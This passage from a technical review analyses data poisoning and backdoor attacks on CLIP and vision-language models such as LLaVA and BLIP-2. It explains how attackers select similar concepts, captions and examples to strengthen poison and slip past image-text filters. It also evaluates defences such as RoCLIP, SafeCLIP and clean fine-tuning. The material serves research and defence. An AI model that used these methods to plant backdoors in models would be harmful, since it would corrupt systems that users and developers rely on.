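Counting pairs ignores any differences in their influence on the model. *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, 2023), which introduced the RoCLIP defence, explains why some pairs may have more influence than others. Clean pairs from one category resemble each other, so their gradients point in similar directions and add up to a large change in the model. A photo of a deer with a caption about a truck resembles neither the clean deer pairs nor the clean truck pairs, so the gradients from those pairs do little to reinforce its own.

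A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. If $n$ gradients $g_1,\dots,g_n$ each have length 1, and the average cosine between two different ones is $c$, their sum has length

$$\Big\lVert\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i\Big\rVert=\sqrt{n+n(n-1)c}$$

With illustrative values for $c$, the 900 clean pairs and 100 poison pairs from the earlier example give these results:

| Pairs | Average cosine between gradients | Length of the sum |
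|---|---|---|
| 900 clean pairs | 0.3 | 494 |
| 100 unrelated poison pairs | 0 | 10 |
| 100 similar poison pairs | 0.3 | 55 |

The clean pairs outnumber the poison pairs by nine to one. Their combined gradient is 49 times as large as that of the poison pairs if the poison pairs are unrelated, but only nine times as large if they are similar. The attacker can therefore make the poison gradient more than five times as large relative to the clean gradient by choosing pairs that reinforce one another, without adding more poison pairs.

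In practice the gradients differ in length. Early in training, a mismatched pair's gradient can be about ten times as long as a clean pair's, as in the earlier example of sheep captions and aeroplane photos. The similar poison pairs would then come out slightly ahead of the clean ones, at 554 to 494, while the unrelated poison pairs would reach only 100. The advantage would fade as the model learned the poison.

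Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman offer indirect evidence for their account. They trained a model with RoCLIP, a defence that periodically replaces each image's own caption with the most similar one from a large random pool. In the training data, 15 poison pairs linked a deer image to truck captions. The researchers regularly looked up which caption in the pool was most similar to each image. Most clean images matched a caption from their own category, but the poisoned images usually did not match a truck caption. Because RoCLIP was already weakening the false link, the experiment doesn't show how quickly an undefended model would have learned it.

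An undefended model can evidently learn such links by the end of training, even if it learns them more slowly at first. In the same paper, the researchers trained an undefended CLIP model on a million pairs for 24 epochs, with 50 false captions for each of 16 target images. The model assigned 15 of the 16 images to the attacker's class.

The poison pairs for each of those images also shared one photo, and their captions all described one class, so their gradients probably reinforced one another strongly. AtoB's poison pairs vary in both photo and caption, so they may reinforce one another less, which could be a further reason why a whole concept is harder to poison than a single image.

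### Robust examples in MP-Nav

After choosing two similar concepts, *MP-Nav* selects what Zhang and colleagues call "robust instances" of them to counter dilution. Their reported results don't separate the effect of this step from the effect of choosing the concepts. Doing so requires attacking the same concept pair once with random examples and once with an equal number of selected ones.

An example could be robust in several ways, whatever method a tool uses. For instance, a photo might keep nearly the same embedding after cropping or compression, or several encoders might recognise it as the same concept. It might also be typical of its concept, so that what the model learns from it applies to many other photos.

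Distance from the concept centre is one way to measure how typical a photo is. If every embedding has length 1 and $i_A$ is the average embedding of concept A's photos $x_1,\dots,x_n$, then the average squared distance from a photo with embedding $z$ to all of them is

$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\lVert z-F(x_j)\rVert^2=2-2\,z\cdot i_A$$

The photo most similar to the image centre is therefore the closest, on average, to the concept's photos. Using it as the source could help Shadowcast, which alters each poison photo to match the embedding of one source photo. Suppose one photo of a check engine light has a similarity of 0.70 to the centre, and another, blurred by glare, has 0.45. Their typical distances from other photos of the light are 0.77 and 1.05. Poison photos matched to the blurred one would be further from most of the photos drivers are likely to take.

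The shared centre $m_A$, which averages the image and text centres, can rank photos differently. The squared distance from a photo to $m_A$ is

$$\lVert z-m_A\rVert^2=1+\lVert m_A\rVert^2-z\cdot i_A-z\cdot t_A$$

so the ranking depends on the sum of the photo's similarities to the concept's photos and to its captions. A photo with similarities of 0.70 and 0.24 has a sum of 0.94, while one with 0.66 and 0.30 has 0.96. The second photo is nearer the shared centre, although it is less typical of the concept's photos. The image centre is the better reference for Shadowcast, which matches images only with other images. For AtoB, it is less obvious which centre would work better, because the attack changes how images relate to text.

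### Choosing a set instead of ranking examples

The examples nearest a concept centre are not necessarily the best set to poison. Liang and colleagues address this problem in BadCLIP++, an attack whose trigger is a small pattern resembling a QR code. They want the model to classify any image with the pattern as a banana. In their main experiments, they poison 1,500 of 500,000 image-caption pairs, or 0.3%.

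Liang and colleagues make the poison by inserting a short description of a banana at a random point in each image's original caption. The new caption still mentions what the image shows, so the poison is harder to detect than if the whole caption were replaced with "a photo of a banana", a mismatch that a filter comparing images with text could easily detect. Inserting the description also makes the poison weaker. When they used this method in their earlier attack, BadCLIP, its success rate fell from 98.81% to 63.22%.

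To recover some of that strength, they select captions that work well together after the insertion. They compute the average embedding of several banana descriptions, $\bar t^*$, and look for a set $\mathcal{S}$ of $K$ captions whose own average is as close to it as possible:

$$\min_{|\mathcal{S}|=K}\Big\lVert\frac1K\sum_{c\in\mathcal{S}}G(\hat c)-\bar t^*\Big\rVert_2$$

Here, $\hat c$ is caption $c$ with the banana description inserted, and $G$ is the text encoder. Checking every set is impossible, since the number of ways to choose 1,500 captions from 500,000 has more than 4,400 digits. Liang and colleagues therefore build the set greedily, one caption at a time, always adding the caption that brings the average closest to the target.

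A one-dimensional example shows how this differs from ranking captions by distance. Let the target be 0 and the candidates 1, 1.1, 1.2 and −1.3, and choose two of them. Ranking takes 1 and 1.1. The greedy method also starts with 1, the nearest candidate, but then adds −1.3, because it lies on the other side of the target:

| Method | Pair | Mean | Average squared distance from the target |
|---|---|---|---|
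| Ranking | 1 and 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Greedy | 1 and −1.3 | −0.15 | 1.35 |
| Best possible mean | 1.2 and −1.3 | −0.05 | 1.57 |

The greedy method comes close to the best mean without reaching it, because it never reconsiders its first choice. It also selects the candidate furthest from the target. For any set of embeddings $z_1,\dots,z_K$ with mean $\bar z$ and any target $t$,

$$\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert z_i-t\rVert^2=\lVert\bar z-t\rVert^2+\frac1K\sum_{i=1}^{K}\lVert z_i-\bar z\rVert^2$$

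Ranking minimises the left-hand side. The greedy method is a heuristic for minimising only the first term on the right, the distance of the mean, and does not account for the second, the spread of the set.

Ignoring the spread can help because unwanted content may cancel out. The captions nearest the banana descriptions might nearly all be about fruit bowls and kitchens, so training would link the trigger to kitchens as well as bananas. If banana captions about streets or animals are added, the banana becomes the main thing the captions have in common.

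Liang and colleagues report that ranking performs worse than greedy selection. They also measured the effect of adding greedy selection to a version of the attack with an optimised trigger:

| Success rate | Without greedy selection | With greedy selection |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 91.82% | 98.92% |
| After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data | 89.61% | 93.41% |
| After CleanCLIP | 66.23% | 81.13% |

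CleanCLIP is a defence that fine-tunes the model on clean data with extra objectives for images and text separately. Greedy selection made the most difference against this defence, raising attack success by about 15 points. Accuracy on clean images barely changed, at 58.75% without greedy selection and 58.81% with it. The gains may depend on the optimised trigger, which was already part of the attack when the researchers added greedy selection. The results also don't show how much of the improvement ranking alone would have achieved.

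It is uncertain how well greedy selection would work in an attack without a trigger. In BadCLIP++, every test image contains the same pattern as the poisoned images. AtoB has no such pattern, so its poison can affect new photos and captions only if they resemble the training examples. A selected set with a well-placed mean could still consist of unusual examples that resemble very few new photos or captions.

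### Captions whose background fits the false class

*ToxicTextCLIP* selects captions by what they describe besides the class. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a photo of a dog as a boat, and pairs the photo with real boat captions. A caption such as "a boat on a trailer in a car park" also contains a lot about cars and roads. "A boat at anchor in a quiet bay" is a better choice because its background suggests boats too.

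The selector first separates the background from the class. For each caption about the destination class, it creates every version that results from deleting up to a fixed number of words. For a 12-word caption and a limit of three words, there are 298 versions. It then picks the version $S$ with the highest score

$$\cos\big(G(S),F(x)\big)-\cos\big(G(S),Z_B\big)$$

where $x$ is the caption's original photo and $Z_B$ is the average embedding of several text prompts that name class B. A high score means that the remaining words still describe the photo but say little about the class. For the boat captions, this should usually remove the word "boat".

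Next, the selector ranks the original captions by the similarity between their backgrounds and $Z_B$. Because the backgrounds leave out the class, this similarity measures how much a caption suggests boats even without the word. Many captions score low, and for two example classes, "bucket" and "hare", more than half had a background similarity below 60%.

An augmenter then expands the best captions into a larger set. It combines each caption's embedding with that of its photo and uses a text decoder to generate new captions from the result. From these, it repeatedly adds the caption least similar in wording to those already chosen, measured by Jaccard similarity (the number of words two captions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two).

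The headline result is a success rate of 95.83% on Conceptual Captions. The baseline in this test was AtoB's single-image variant. The researchers repeated the test without the selector, using random captions of the destination class, and without the augmenter. They did the same for two backdoors, in which adding a certain word or sentence to any search should make it return boats:

| Version | One target image, success | Word trigger, Hit@1 | Sentence trigger, Hit@1 |
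|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 62.50% | 72.13% | 64.41% |
| Without selector | 87.50% or 83.33% | 65.26% | 78.91% |
| Without augmenter | 83.33% or 87.50% | 81.32% | 91.34% |
| Complete method | 95.83% | 92.66% | 98.68% |

Two cells contain alternative values because the paper's results table and text differ. The table gives 87.50% without the selector and 83.33% without the augmenter, while the text reverses these figures.

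The single-image test used only 24 target images. The complete method succeeded on 23 of them, the two reduced versions on 21 and 20, and the baseline, which uses ordinary captions of the class, on 15. Fisher's exact test, which is suited to small samples, gives $p \approx 0.6$ for 23 against 21 and $p \approx 0.35$ for 23 against 20, so chance could easily explain either difference. The difference between the complete method and the baseline is more convincing ($p \approx 0.01$). The complete method probably works better than ordinary captions, but this test can't show how much the selector contributes.

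The backdoor results give stronger support for the selector. Judging by the percentages, they are based on several hundred searches. Removing the selector lowered Hit@1 by 27 points for the word trigger and 20 for the sentence trigger. With the word trigger, this left the attack below the baseline, so generating new text from poorly chosen captions may have been harmful. But the selected captions in these attacks describe classes other than boats, and the model has to learn to ignore them and respond to the trigger. Good background captions could help for different reasons when there is no trigger.

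The selection didn't require access to the victim's model. The researchers used OpenAI's CLIP, whose image encoder is a transformer, to choose captions. They attacked models they trained from scratch with a different type of image encoder, ResNet-50. This suggests that a caption's suitability depends more on its meaning than on the details of one encoder.

### Typical or varied examples

An attacker can choose poison examples that are all close to the concept centre or ones that are spread across the concept. Similar examples reinforce the same change to the model, but they may affect only test photos that resemble them.

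To see the trade-off, suppose photos of the source concept vary along one dimension and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Assume that a poison photo affects only test photos within 0.5 of it, and that the model misreads a test photo if enough poison photos are nearby. The attacker has 30 poison photos:

| Placement | Test photos misread if 10 nearby poison photos are enough | Test photos misread if it takes 20 |
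|---|---|---|
| All 30 at the centre | 38% | 38% |
| 10 each at −1, 0 and 1 | 87% | 0% |

Spreading the poison over more of the concept more than doubles the success rate if 10 photos are enough, but makes the attack fail completely if 20 are needed. Concentrating the poison is therefore better when the attacker has little of it or the source concept has a lot of clean data. Spreading it is better when the attacker has plenty.

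Dilution also varies within a concept. If the 900 clean photos in the earlier example follow the same distribution, about 345 lie within 0.5 of the centre, but only 218 lie within 0.5 of the point at 1. If 100 poison photos were placed at the centre, they would make up 22% of the photos within that distance, compared with 31% at the other point. Poison photos at the centre are close to the most test photos, but also to the most clean training photos. Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, and a poison pair's influence doesn't stop at a fixed distance, so these numbers only illustrate the trade-off.

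Published attacks provide evidence both for concentrating the poisoned examples and for varying them. BadCLIP++'s success rate rose from 84.30% to 91.82% when Liang and colleagues optimised its trigger to pull the embeddings of all triggered images closer together. New images with the trigger also land in this tight group, so the attack loses little by concentrating on it. An attacker who relies on ordinary photos of boats can't add a trigger to the test photos, and so has more reason to vary the poisoned examples.

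Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman recommend varied captions even when the target is a single image. They say this ensures that the poison affects the image encoder and not just the projection layers, the final part of the network, which map its output into the joint embedding space. *ToxicTextCLIP* generates captions that share few words, yet their embeddings lie closer to the centre of the destination class than those of the original captions do, so captions can differ in wording and still mean nearly the same thing.

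Poisoned examples that are similar to each other may also be easier for a defender to find. Duplicate removal would delete repeated copies of a photo, although an attacker can avoid exact matches by adding slight noise to the images or changing a few words in the captions. These changes barely move the embeddings, so a search for unusually dense groups could still find the poison. This search would work best if the group lay apart from the clean data. A dense group of poison photos would be much harder to distinguish among thousands of clean photos of the same concept, where typical examples are most likely to lie.

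## Attacks in which a concept is itself the trigger

AtoB and Shadowcast make a model mistake one concept for another. Some newer attacks instead use an ordinary concept as the trigger of a backdoor, so nobody has to alter a photo to set it off. Whenever a photo strongly shows water, for example, a classifier might label it "aeroplane", or a captioning model might add a phrase that the attacker wrote. The wrong output need not be related to the subject of the photo, which could be a duck, a boat or a swimmer.

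The attackers in this research also have more power than attackers who can only publish poison pairs on the web. They control the training data and the training process, as a company does when it fine-tunes a model for someone else.

### Relabelling images by concept strength

*C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes the Concept Confusion Attack on image classifiers. Each classifier consists of CLIP's image encoder, without the text encoder, and a classification head that turns the embedding into a class label.

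The attacker first needs a measure of how strongly an image shows the trigger concept. In their main experiments, Hu and colleagues use TCAV, a method from research on interpreting neural networks. They embed 50 images that contain the concept and 50 random images that don't, then train a linear support vector machine, which finds the flat boundary that separates the two groups by the widest margin. The vector $v$ at right angles to this boundary is the concept direction. The strength of the concept in image $x$ is

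$$r(x)=\frac{F(x)\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert^2}$$

where $F$ is the image encoder. The attacker scores every training image and gives the highest-scoring ones the target label:

$$\mathcal{P}=\{(x,y_{\text{target}}) : r(x)\ge\sigma\}$$

The poison rate determines the threshold $\sigma$. At a rate of 1%, the attack relabels the top 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photos in ten classes, and the rest keep their correct labels. (An appendix gives the rate as 99%, which is probably the percentile of the threshold.)

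The attacker then fine-tunes the head and the last nine layers of the encoder. If the head is linear, each relabelled image adds a multiple of its embedding to the weights of the target class. The images may show different objects, whose contributions partly cancel, but they all score highly on the concept direction, so their contributions along that direction add up. The classifier therefore learns to choose the target class when an image scores highly on the concept.

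Clean pairs dilute the backdoor less here than in AtoB, which leaves those pairs in the data. Relabelling removes the correct label from the strongest examples of the concept, so the remaining clean images counteract the backdoor mainly near the threshold.

### Concept directions and concept centres

A concept direction measures how strongly one feature is present, whereas a concept centre shows where a category lies. Take four photos with two-dimensional embeddings of length 1:

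| Photo | Embedding | Score on the water direction | Cosine with the boat centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat at sea | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Boat on a trailer | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.89 |
| Duck on a lake | (0.96, −0.28) | 0.96 | 0.18 |
| Dog on a lawn | (0, −1) | 0 | −0.89 |

The boundary that best separates the two photos with water from the two without is vertical, so the water direction is (1, 0). The image centre of the boats is the average of their embeddings, (0.4, 0.8). A threshold of 0.7 on the water direction selects the boat at sea and the duck. The centre groups the boat at sea with the boat on the trailer, although only the first has water.

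An attacker would use the direction to trigger the same output across many categories, and the centre to compare two categories before swapping them. The direction also depends on which random images serve as negative examples. If they were all of deserts, the "water" direction might measure the colour blue as much as water.

### How well the concept triggers work

Hu and colleagues report their main results for ten trigger concepts on each of three datasets. The attack succeeds when the classifier gives the target label to a test image that scores highly for the concept.

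| Dataset | Success rate | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy without the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 96.4–97.8% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 93.5–96.4% | 83.6–85.1% | 85.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 90.0–93.6% | 73.7–76.2% | 76.6% |

The choice of concept appears to make little difference to the attack's success, but the table may understate the difference because its ten CIFAR-10 concepts are the most successful of the 30 that Hu and colleagues tested. The other 20 still had success rates of about 98% or 99%. The lists for the other two datasets contain different concepts, also in descending order of success, so they may be selections too.

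Some of the CIFAR-10 results are also less impressive than they look, because "airplane" was both the target class and one of the trigger concepts. The images that score highest for this concept are probably aeroplanes, so relabelling them changes little, and a clean classifier would already give most of them the target label. Hu and colleagues do not report how often a clean classifier assigns the target label for any of the concepts.

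Other triggers included "oven", "cushion" and "refrigerator", but CIFAR-10's classes are all animals and vehicles, so few if any of its photos can show an oven. The 500 images that score highest for "oven" might be boxy trucks, for example. The experiment shows that a high score on a direction can work as a trigger, but not that a photo of a real oven would set off the backdoor.

At a lower poisoning rate of 0.1%, or 50 relabelled images, the attack still had a 100% success rate for all three concepts tested. However, if the threshold selects the same share of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, each of these results rests on only about ten images. When either of two concepts could trigger the attack, the success rate fell to between 93.2% and 96.7%. Hu and colleagues suspect that correlations between the concepts interfere with the attack.

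### Adding a phrase to captions and answers

*Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to models that write text. Its first attack, Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, also relabels the images in which a concept is strongest, but here the label is a caption or an answer.

Shen and colleagues used a language model to list the objects in COCO's captions and kept the 100 most common concepts. They used CLIP to estimate how likely each concept was to be in each training image, then trained a small two-layer classifier to predict these estimates from the features of the victim's own image encoder. The attacker chooses a concept and inserts the phrase "bad model with backdoor injection" into the captions of the images that score in the top 1% for it. Training changes only the component that connects the image encoder to the language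 model, both of which stay frozen.

The results below use "dog" as the trigger. CIDEr measures how closely captions match those that people wrote, and higher is better.

| Model | Dataset | Success rate | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Flickr8k | 83.0% | 119.7 | 116.7 |
| BLIP-2 | Flickr30k | 100% | 96.6 | 92.3 |
| BLIP-2 | COCO | 96.2% | 144.5 | 139.9 |
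| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr8k | 100% | 104.8 | 97.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Flickr30k | 95.8% | 92.9 | 83.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | COCO | 100% | 137.8 | 118.0 |

The attack also worked on OK-VQA, a set of questions about images, with a success rate of 82.4% for BLIP-2 and 98.1% for LLaVA. But the poisoned LLaVA model wrote noticeably worse captions for ordinary images, especially on COCO, where its CIDEr score fell by 14%.

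This attack depends heavily on control over training. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}+\gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{poison}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the poisoned examples count. For LLaVA on Flickr8k, the success rate was 0% with $\gamma=1$, 33% with 10, 67% with 100 and 100% with 1,000. An attacker who can only add image-text pairs can't set this weight, so the results say little about poisoning through a web crawl.

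The choice of concept mattered more than it did for the classifiers. With BLIP-2 on Flickr8k, success ranged from 70% for "grass" to 100% for "snow", "water" and several others. Attributes varied even more, from 35.7% for "curved" to 100% for "yellow". The ranking also changed between datasets, with "dirt" reaching 100% on Flickr8k but only 61.5% on COCO. The test groups were also small. In an example from Shen and colleagues, 30 of Flickr8k's 1,000 test images exceed the threshold, so each image would change the success rate by more than three percentage points.

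An image can contain a concept without scoring high on it. Dogs, for example, are so common in Flickr8k that most photos of them fall below a 1% threshold and keep their normal captions. The model has to learn to react to a very prominent dog and ignore one in the background. Shen and colleagues measure success only on images above the threshold and do not report how often the phrase appears for images just below it, which an attacker who wants to stay hidden would need to know.

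### Replacing a label that is absent from the poison

The second attack is closer to a concept swap: it makes a model replace a chosen word, such as "cat", with the name of something else. Shen and colleagues change the features by which the model recognises a cat. They remove every example with "cat" in its text before they train the backdoor, so the model doesn't learn a false caption for a photo of a cat.

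To do this, they add a concept bottleneck layer to the model during training. The layer turns the model's internal state into activations for 100 visual features, such as "pointed ears", "soft fur" and "whisker length", and uses them to predict the next word. Each word has a weight for each feature. A simplified example has two features and two words:

| Feature | Activation | Weight for "cat" | Weight for "dog" |
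|---|---|---|---|
| Whiskers | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Fur | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |

Multiplying and adding gives "cat" a score of 4 and "dog" a score of 3, so the model writes "cat". If the activation for whiskers falls to zero, the score for "cat" drops to 2 and the model writes "dog" instead. If the activation for fur also falls to zero, both scores are zero, which is why suppressing too many features can damage the captions.

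In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues suppress the 20 features with the largest weights for "cat". They freeze the bottleneck layer and train the component that connects the image encoder to the language model with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}=\text{MSE}(\mathcal{A},\hat{\mathcal{A}})+\lambda_{\text{reg}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}+\lambda_{\text{sup}}\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$$

Here, $\mathcal{A}$ contains the activations, and $\hat{\mathcal{A}}$ is a copy with the 20 chosen features set to zero. The first term pushes those features towards zero in photos of other things. The second makes the model's ordinary output agree with the bottleneck layer's output, so the change carries over. The third rewards correct captions, and without it the model wrote nonsense. The attacker then removes the bottleneck layer, which restores the model's original architecture.

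Success means that the clean model's caption contains "cat" and the poisoned model's caption doesn't. By this definition, "kitten" counts as a success, as does a caption that omits the animal. Shen and colleagues therefore used another language model to sort the successes. Their counts imply 176 test images, which gives a stricter success rate for captions that name something else:

| LLaVA-1.5 trained on | "Cat" missing | Something else named | CIDEr, clean model | CIDEr, poisoned model |
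|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr8k | 34.1% | 31% | 104.8 | 96.6 |
| Flickr30k | 70.5% | 61% | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| COCO | 98.9% | 72% | 137.9 | 118.5 |

The attack causes substitutions, but fewer than the headline figure of 98.9% suggests. On Flickr8k, the change also often failed to carry over to the ordinary output. The bottleneck layer's own output dropped "cat" in 98.9% of cases, compared with 34.1% for the model that the attacker would release.

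After training on Flickr8k, BLIP-2 omitted "cat" in 69.7% of cases. Four other attacks that Shen and colleagues adapted for comparison reached 47% to 49%, so changing the features gave an advantage of only about 21 points. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, success ranged from 47.1% for "shirt" to 98.8% for "black".

The target is unseen only during backdoor training. Shen and colleagues remove "cat" from the data for that stage but not for the earlier one, which trains the bottleneck layer, and the pretrained models already represent cats. The attack shows that the backdoor can form without examples of the target, but not that it works on a concept absent from all of the model's training.

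Once the features of a cat are weak, the model outputs whichever word scores highest, so the attacker doesn't choose "dog" either. Similarity to the target probably influences which word that is, since the model sometimes described a woman as a man and a vase as a bouquet of flowers. But after training on Flickr8k, where dogs are very common, it also labelled zebras and giraffes as dogs. A word's frequency in the training data may therefore matter too.

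Suppressing shared features can also affect other concepts. After the attack on "cat", the failure rate rose from 52% to 97% for "teddy" and from 20% to 80% for "mouse", but barely changed for "bus" and "balcony". Shen and colleagues attribute the increases to a connection in meaning with cats. That is plausible for a furry toy but less so for "mouse", because many photographed mice are computer mice. The experiment doesn't test which features caused the errors.

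### Keeping several associations apart

*MTAttack* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) studies attacks that teach one model several false associations, using pixel patterns as triggers. For example, one pattern is meant to make the model describe Joe Biden, and another Elon Musk. If images with different patterns have similar embeddings, the model may respond to a trigger with the wrong person.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues optimise all the patterns together. Images with the same pattern form a group in embedding space, which they call a proxy class, and each group has a prototype, a vector that serves as its centre. Let $s(i,k)$ be the cosine similarity between an image with pattern $i$ and prototype $k$, with $k=0$ for clean images. For an image with pattern $i$, the separation loss is

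$$\ell_i=\log\Big(1+\sum_{k\neq i}e^{\,s(i,k)-s(i,i)}\Big)$$

This is the same as CLIP's image-to-text loss at a temperature of 1, with prototypes in place of captions. A second loss pulls each image towards its own prototype. The attacker then adds the patterns to training images and writes the false captions, and the victim fine-tunes the model normally.

With four targets on Flickr30k, MTAttack made Qwen2.5-VL-7B produce the intended false description in 95.6% of tests and the description for another trigger in 4.3%. VL-Trojan, an earlier attack that optimises each pattern separately, produced the intended description in 40.8% of tests and confused the targets in 46.2%. With eight targets on LLaVA-1.5, MTAttack still succeeded 96.8% of the time.

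These comparisons suggest that separation helps, but the attacks also differ in other ways. When Wang and colleagues removed the separation loss in a test on LLaVA with four targets, success fell only from 99.4% to 98.5%. The second loss may already have kept the groups apart. Repeating the test on Qwen, where the earlier attack often failed, would give better evidence.

Wang and colleagues also compare MTAttack with Shadowcast, whose success rate fell from 98.7% with one target to 82.7% with four. They attribute the decline to confusion among the targets, but the model confused one target with another in only 4.8% of the four-target tests and produced none of the attacker's targets in another 12.5%.

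MTAttack's results are compatible with the case for similar pairs, because the two arguments concern different distances. In a swap, similarity between source and destination may reduce how far the poison has to move an embedding. When an attack plants several associations, the sources need to be distinct from one another so that the model matches each input to the intended false answer.

An attacker could choose pairs in which each source is similar to its target but the sources are far from each other. Suppose the photos of four medicines lie at angles of 0°, 10°, 80° and 90° in embedding space, and the attacker wants the first mistaken for the second and the third for the fourth. The cosine similarity is 0.98 within each pair but only 0.17 between the two sources, the first and third medicines. If the angles were 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°, each pair would be just as similar, but the sources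 would have a similarity of 0.94, and poison for one could easily affect the other. Yang and colleagues' tests of AtoB with two pairs of classes show that several swaps can coexist, although they didn't vary how far apart the pairs were.

Wang and colleagues found that images with a trigger pattern didn't need to lie near real photos of the target, as long as they lay far from clean images. The pattern moves every test image into a region with almost no clean training data, so there are few clean examples to weaken the false association. A concept swap adds no pattern, so photos of medicine A stay among the clean examples of A, and choosing a distant target doesn't give the attacker this advantage.

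## Defences and what similar concepts do to them

A defence against data poisoning needs some difference between poison pairs and clean ones, such as a caption that doesn't fit its photo. When an attacker makes a model confuse two similar concepts, that difference may be much smaller. Researchers have rarely tested defences on similar concepts, so for most defences we can only infer the effect of similarity from how they work.

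### Checking whether image and text match

Yang and colleagues introduced the AtoB attack in a 2022 paper that also proposed a filter against it. The defender embeds every training pair with a trusted CLIP model and deletes the pairs whose image and text are too dissimilar. The defender chooses the cut-off by checking a random sample by hand. On Flickr-PASCAL, the cut-off was a similarity of 0.20, halfway between the typical values for clean pairs (0.25) and poison pairs (0.15).

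The filter stopped the sheep-to-aeroplane attack. The attack's Hit@10 fell from 0.936 to 0.016, and its MinRank rose from 2.2 to 49.6, close to the value before any fine-tuning. Utility hardly changed. Hit@10 for finding images from text was 0.970, compared with 0.971 for the clean model.

Sheep and aeroplanes are an easy case. The caption and three photos from the earlier example of similar and distant concepts show a harder one:

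| Photo | Similarity to the caption | With a cut-off of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| The caption's own photo of A | 0.30 | Kept |
| A similar concept | 0.27 | Kept |
| A distant concept | 0.15 | Deleted |

The poison pair with the similar concept passes easily because its similarity is 0.27, higher than that of a typical clean pair in Flickr-PASCAL. A cut-off just above 0.27 would remove it, but would also delete about 75% of clean pairs, compared with about 5% for a cut-off of 0.20, if their similarities follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.03.

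A defender could instead check whether a different caption would fit the photo better. The photo of the similar concept might score 0.30 with its own caption and only 0.27 with the false one. But this works only if the encoder reliably distinguishes the two concepts, which is hardest for the pairs that *MP-Nav* searches for. No one appears to have tested either kind of filter on AtoB with similar concepts.

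The filter also depends on a trustworthy encoder. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tried it without one, using a CLIP model trained for one epoch on the poisoned data. They set the cut-off using the known poison pairs, which a real defender couldn't do. When poison made up 0.005% of the data, the filter deleted three-quarters of the poison but also 15.7% of the clean pairs, and the attack still succeeded on more than half of its target images. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the same filter would have deleted 98.3% of the clean pairs.

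In more recent tests, how well a defence worked depended heavily on the attack. Li and colleagues found that a similarity filter removed 99.7% of AtoB's poison pairs but none of Shadowcast's or *MP-Nav*'s. They also tested VDC, which uses a multimodal language model to look for inconsistencies between a picture and its text. VDC removed 99.2% of AtoB's poison pairs, 14% of Shadowcast's and none of *MP-Nav*'s, even though it discarded 23.4% of the clean pairs in both the Shadowcast and *MP-Nav* tests.

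These results don't show that similar concepts caused the failures. Li and colleagues ran *MP-Nav* on a generative model, so it presumably selected examples for Shadowcast, whose captions correctly describe the visible photos. Those examples would pass a check that compares image and text even if the concepts were very different. A better test would use *MP-Nav* with AtoB, where the captions are visibly wrong and only the similarity of the concepts could hide the error.

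### Changing the pairs during training

RoCLIP, a 2023 defence, keeps the suspicious data but stops the model from training on the same false pairs in every epoch. Every third epoch, it makes small alterations to each image, such as cropping, and then re-pairs the image with the most similar caption from a pool. The pool changes throughout training and is about 2% of the size of the dataset. In the other epochs, the model trains on the original pairs, also with small alterations.

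Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman report that RoCLIP reduced the number of successfully poisoned target images from 15 of 16 to two (12.5%), and a backdoor's success rate from 78% to 0%. It also lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet from 9.6% to 6.6%. When they re-paired the images every second epoch, RoCLIP kept the success rate of targeted poisoning at 12.5% even at a 1% poison rate, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 34.9% to 21.3%.

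Similar concepts could make RoCLIP create false pairs even without an attacker. Suppose photos of medicine A have an average similarity of 0.30 to captions about A and 0.27 to captions about a similar medicine, B, with a standard deviation of 0.03 between captions. If the pool has one caption about A and 50 about B, the highest-scoring caption about B will score about 0.34 on average, so RoCLIP would usually pair a photo of A with a caption about B. If the 50 captions were instead about a distant concept with an average similarity of 0.15, the best of them would score only about 0.22, and the caption about A would normally score higher.

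Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman tested RoCLIP on eight pairs of visually similar categories, including cats and dogs, bees and butterflies, and hammers and screwdrivers, and report that it remained effective. But the attack targeted single images, and these categories are common enough for a CLIP model to learn to tell them apart, so two rare medicines in similar packets would be a harder test.

OTCCLIP, from 2025, also gives images new captions. It compares many detailed features of the image with those of the caption, instead of using one embedding for each. This could help when two packets differ only in the name or a coloured stripe, if the encoder captures that detail. Li and colleagues did not include OTCCLIP in their comparison.

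SafeCLIP (2024), from the group behind RoCLIP, sorts the pairs by image-text similarity during training. It trains the model to connect image and text only in the high-similarity pairs, and uses the images and texts of the other pairs separately. It should have the same weakness as the filter, because a false pair with a similarity of 0.27 could enter the high-similarity group, and the model would then be trained to connect its image and text.

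Semantic Shield, the 2024 defence by Ishmam and Thomas, uses a language model's knowledge about the things a caption mentions. For a caption about a dog, this might include fur, a tail and four legs. Training encourages the model to attend to each part of the image in proportion to how well it matches this knowledge. A boat has no fur, so a false link between a dog caption and a boat photo gets little support. A false link to a cat photo would get more, because the photo would match nearly everything on the dog's list. If two medicines both come as white tablets in a box, the defence would need knowledge that separates them, such as the name on the packet.

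### Repairing a poisoned model

A defender who finds the attack after training can fine-tune the model again on clean data. Yang and colleagues did this with Visual Genome. Hit@10 for their sheep-to-aeroplane model fell from 0.936 to 0.032 within 50 training steps, or about 6,400 pairs at their batch size. The repair also worked on boat-to-dog, and utility on COCO was higher than in the clean model.

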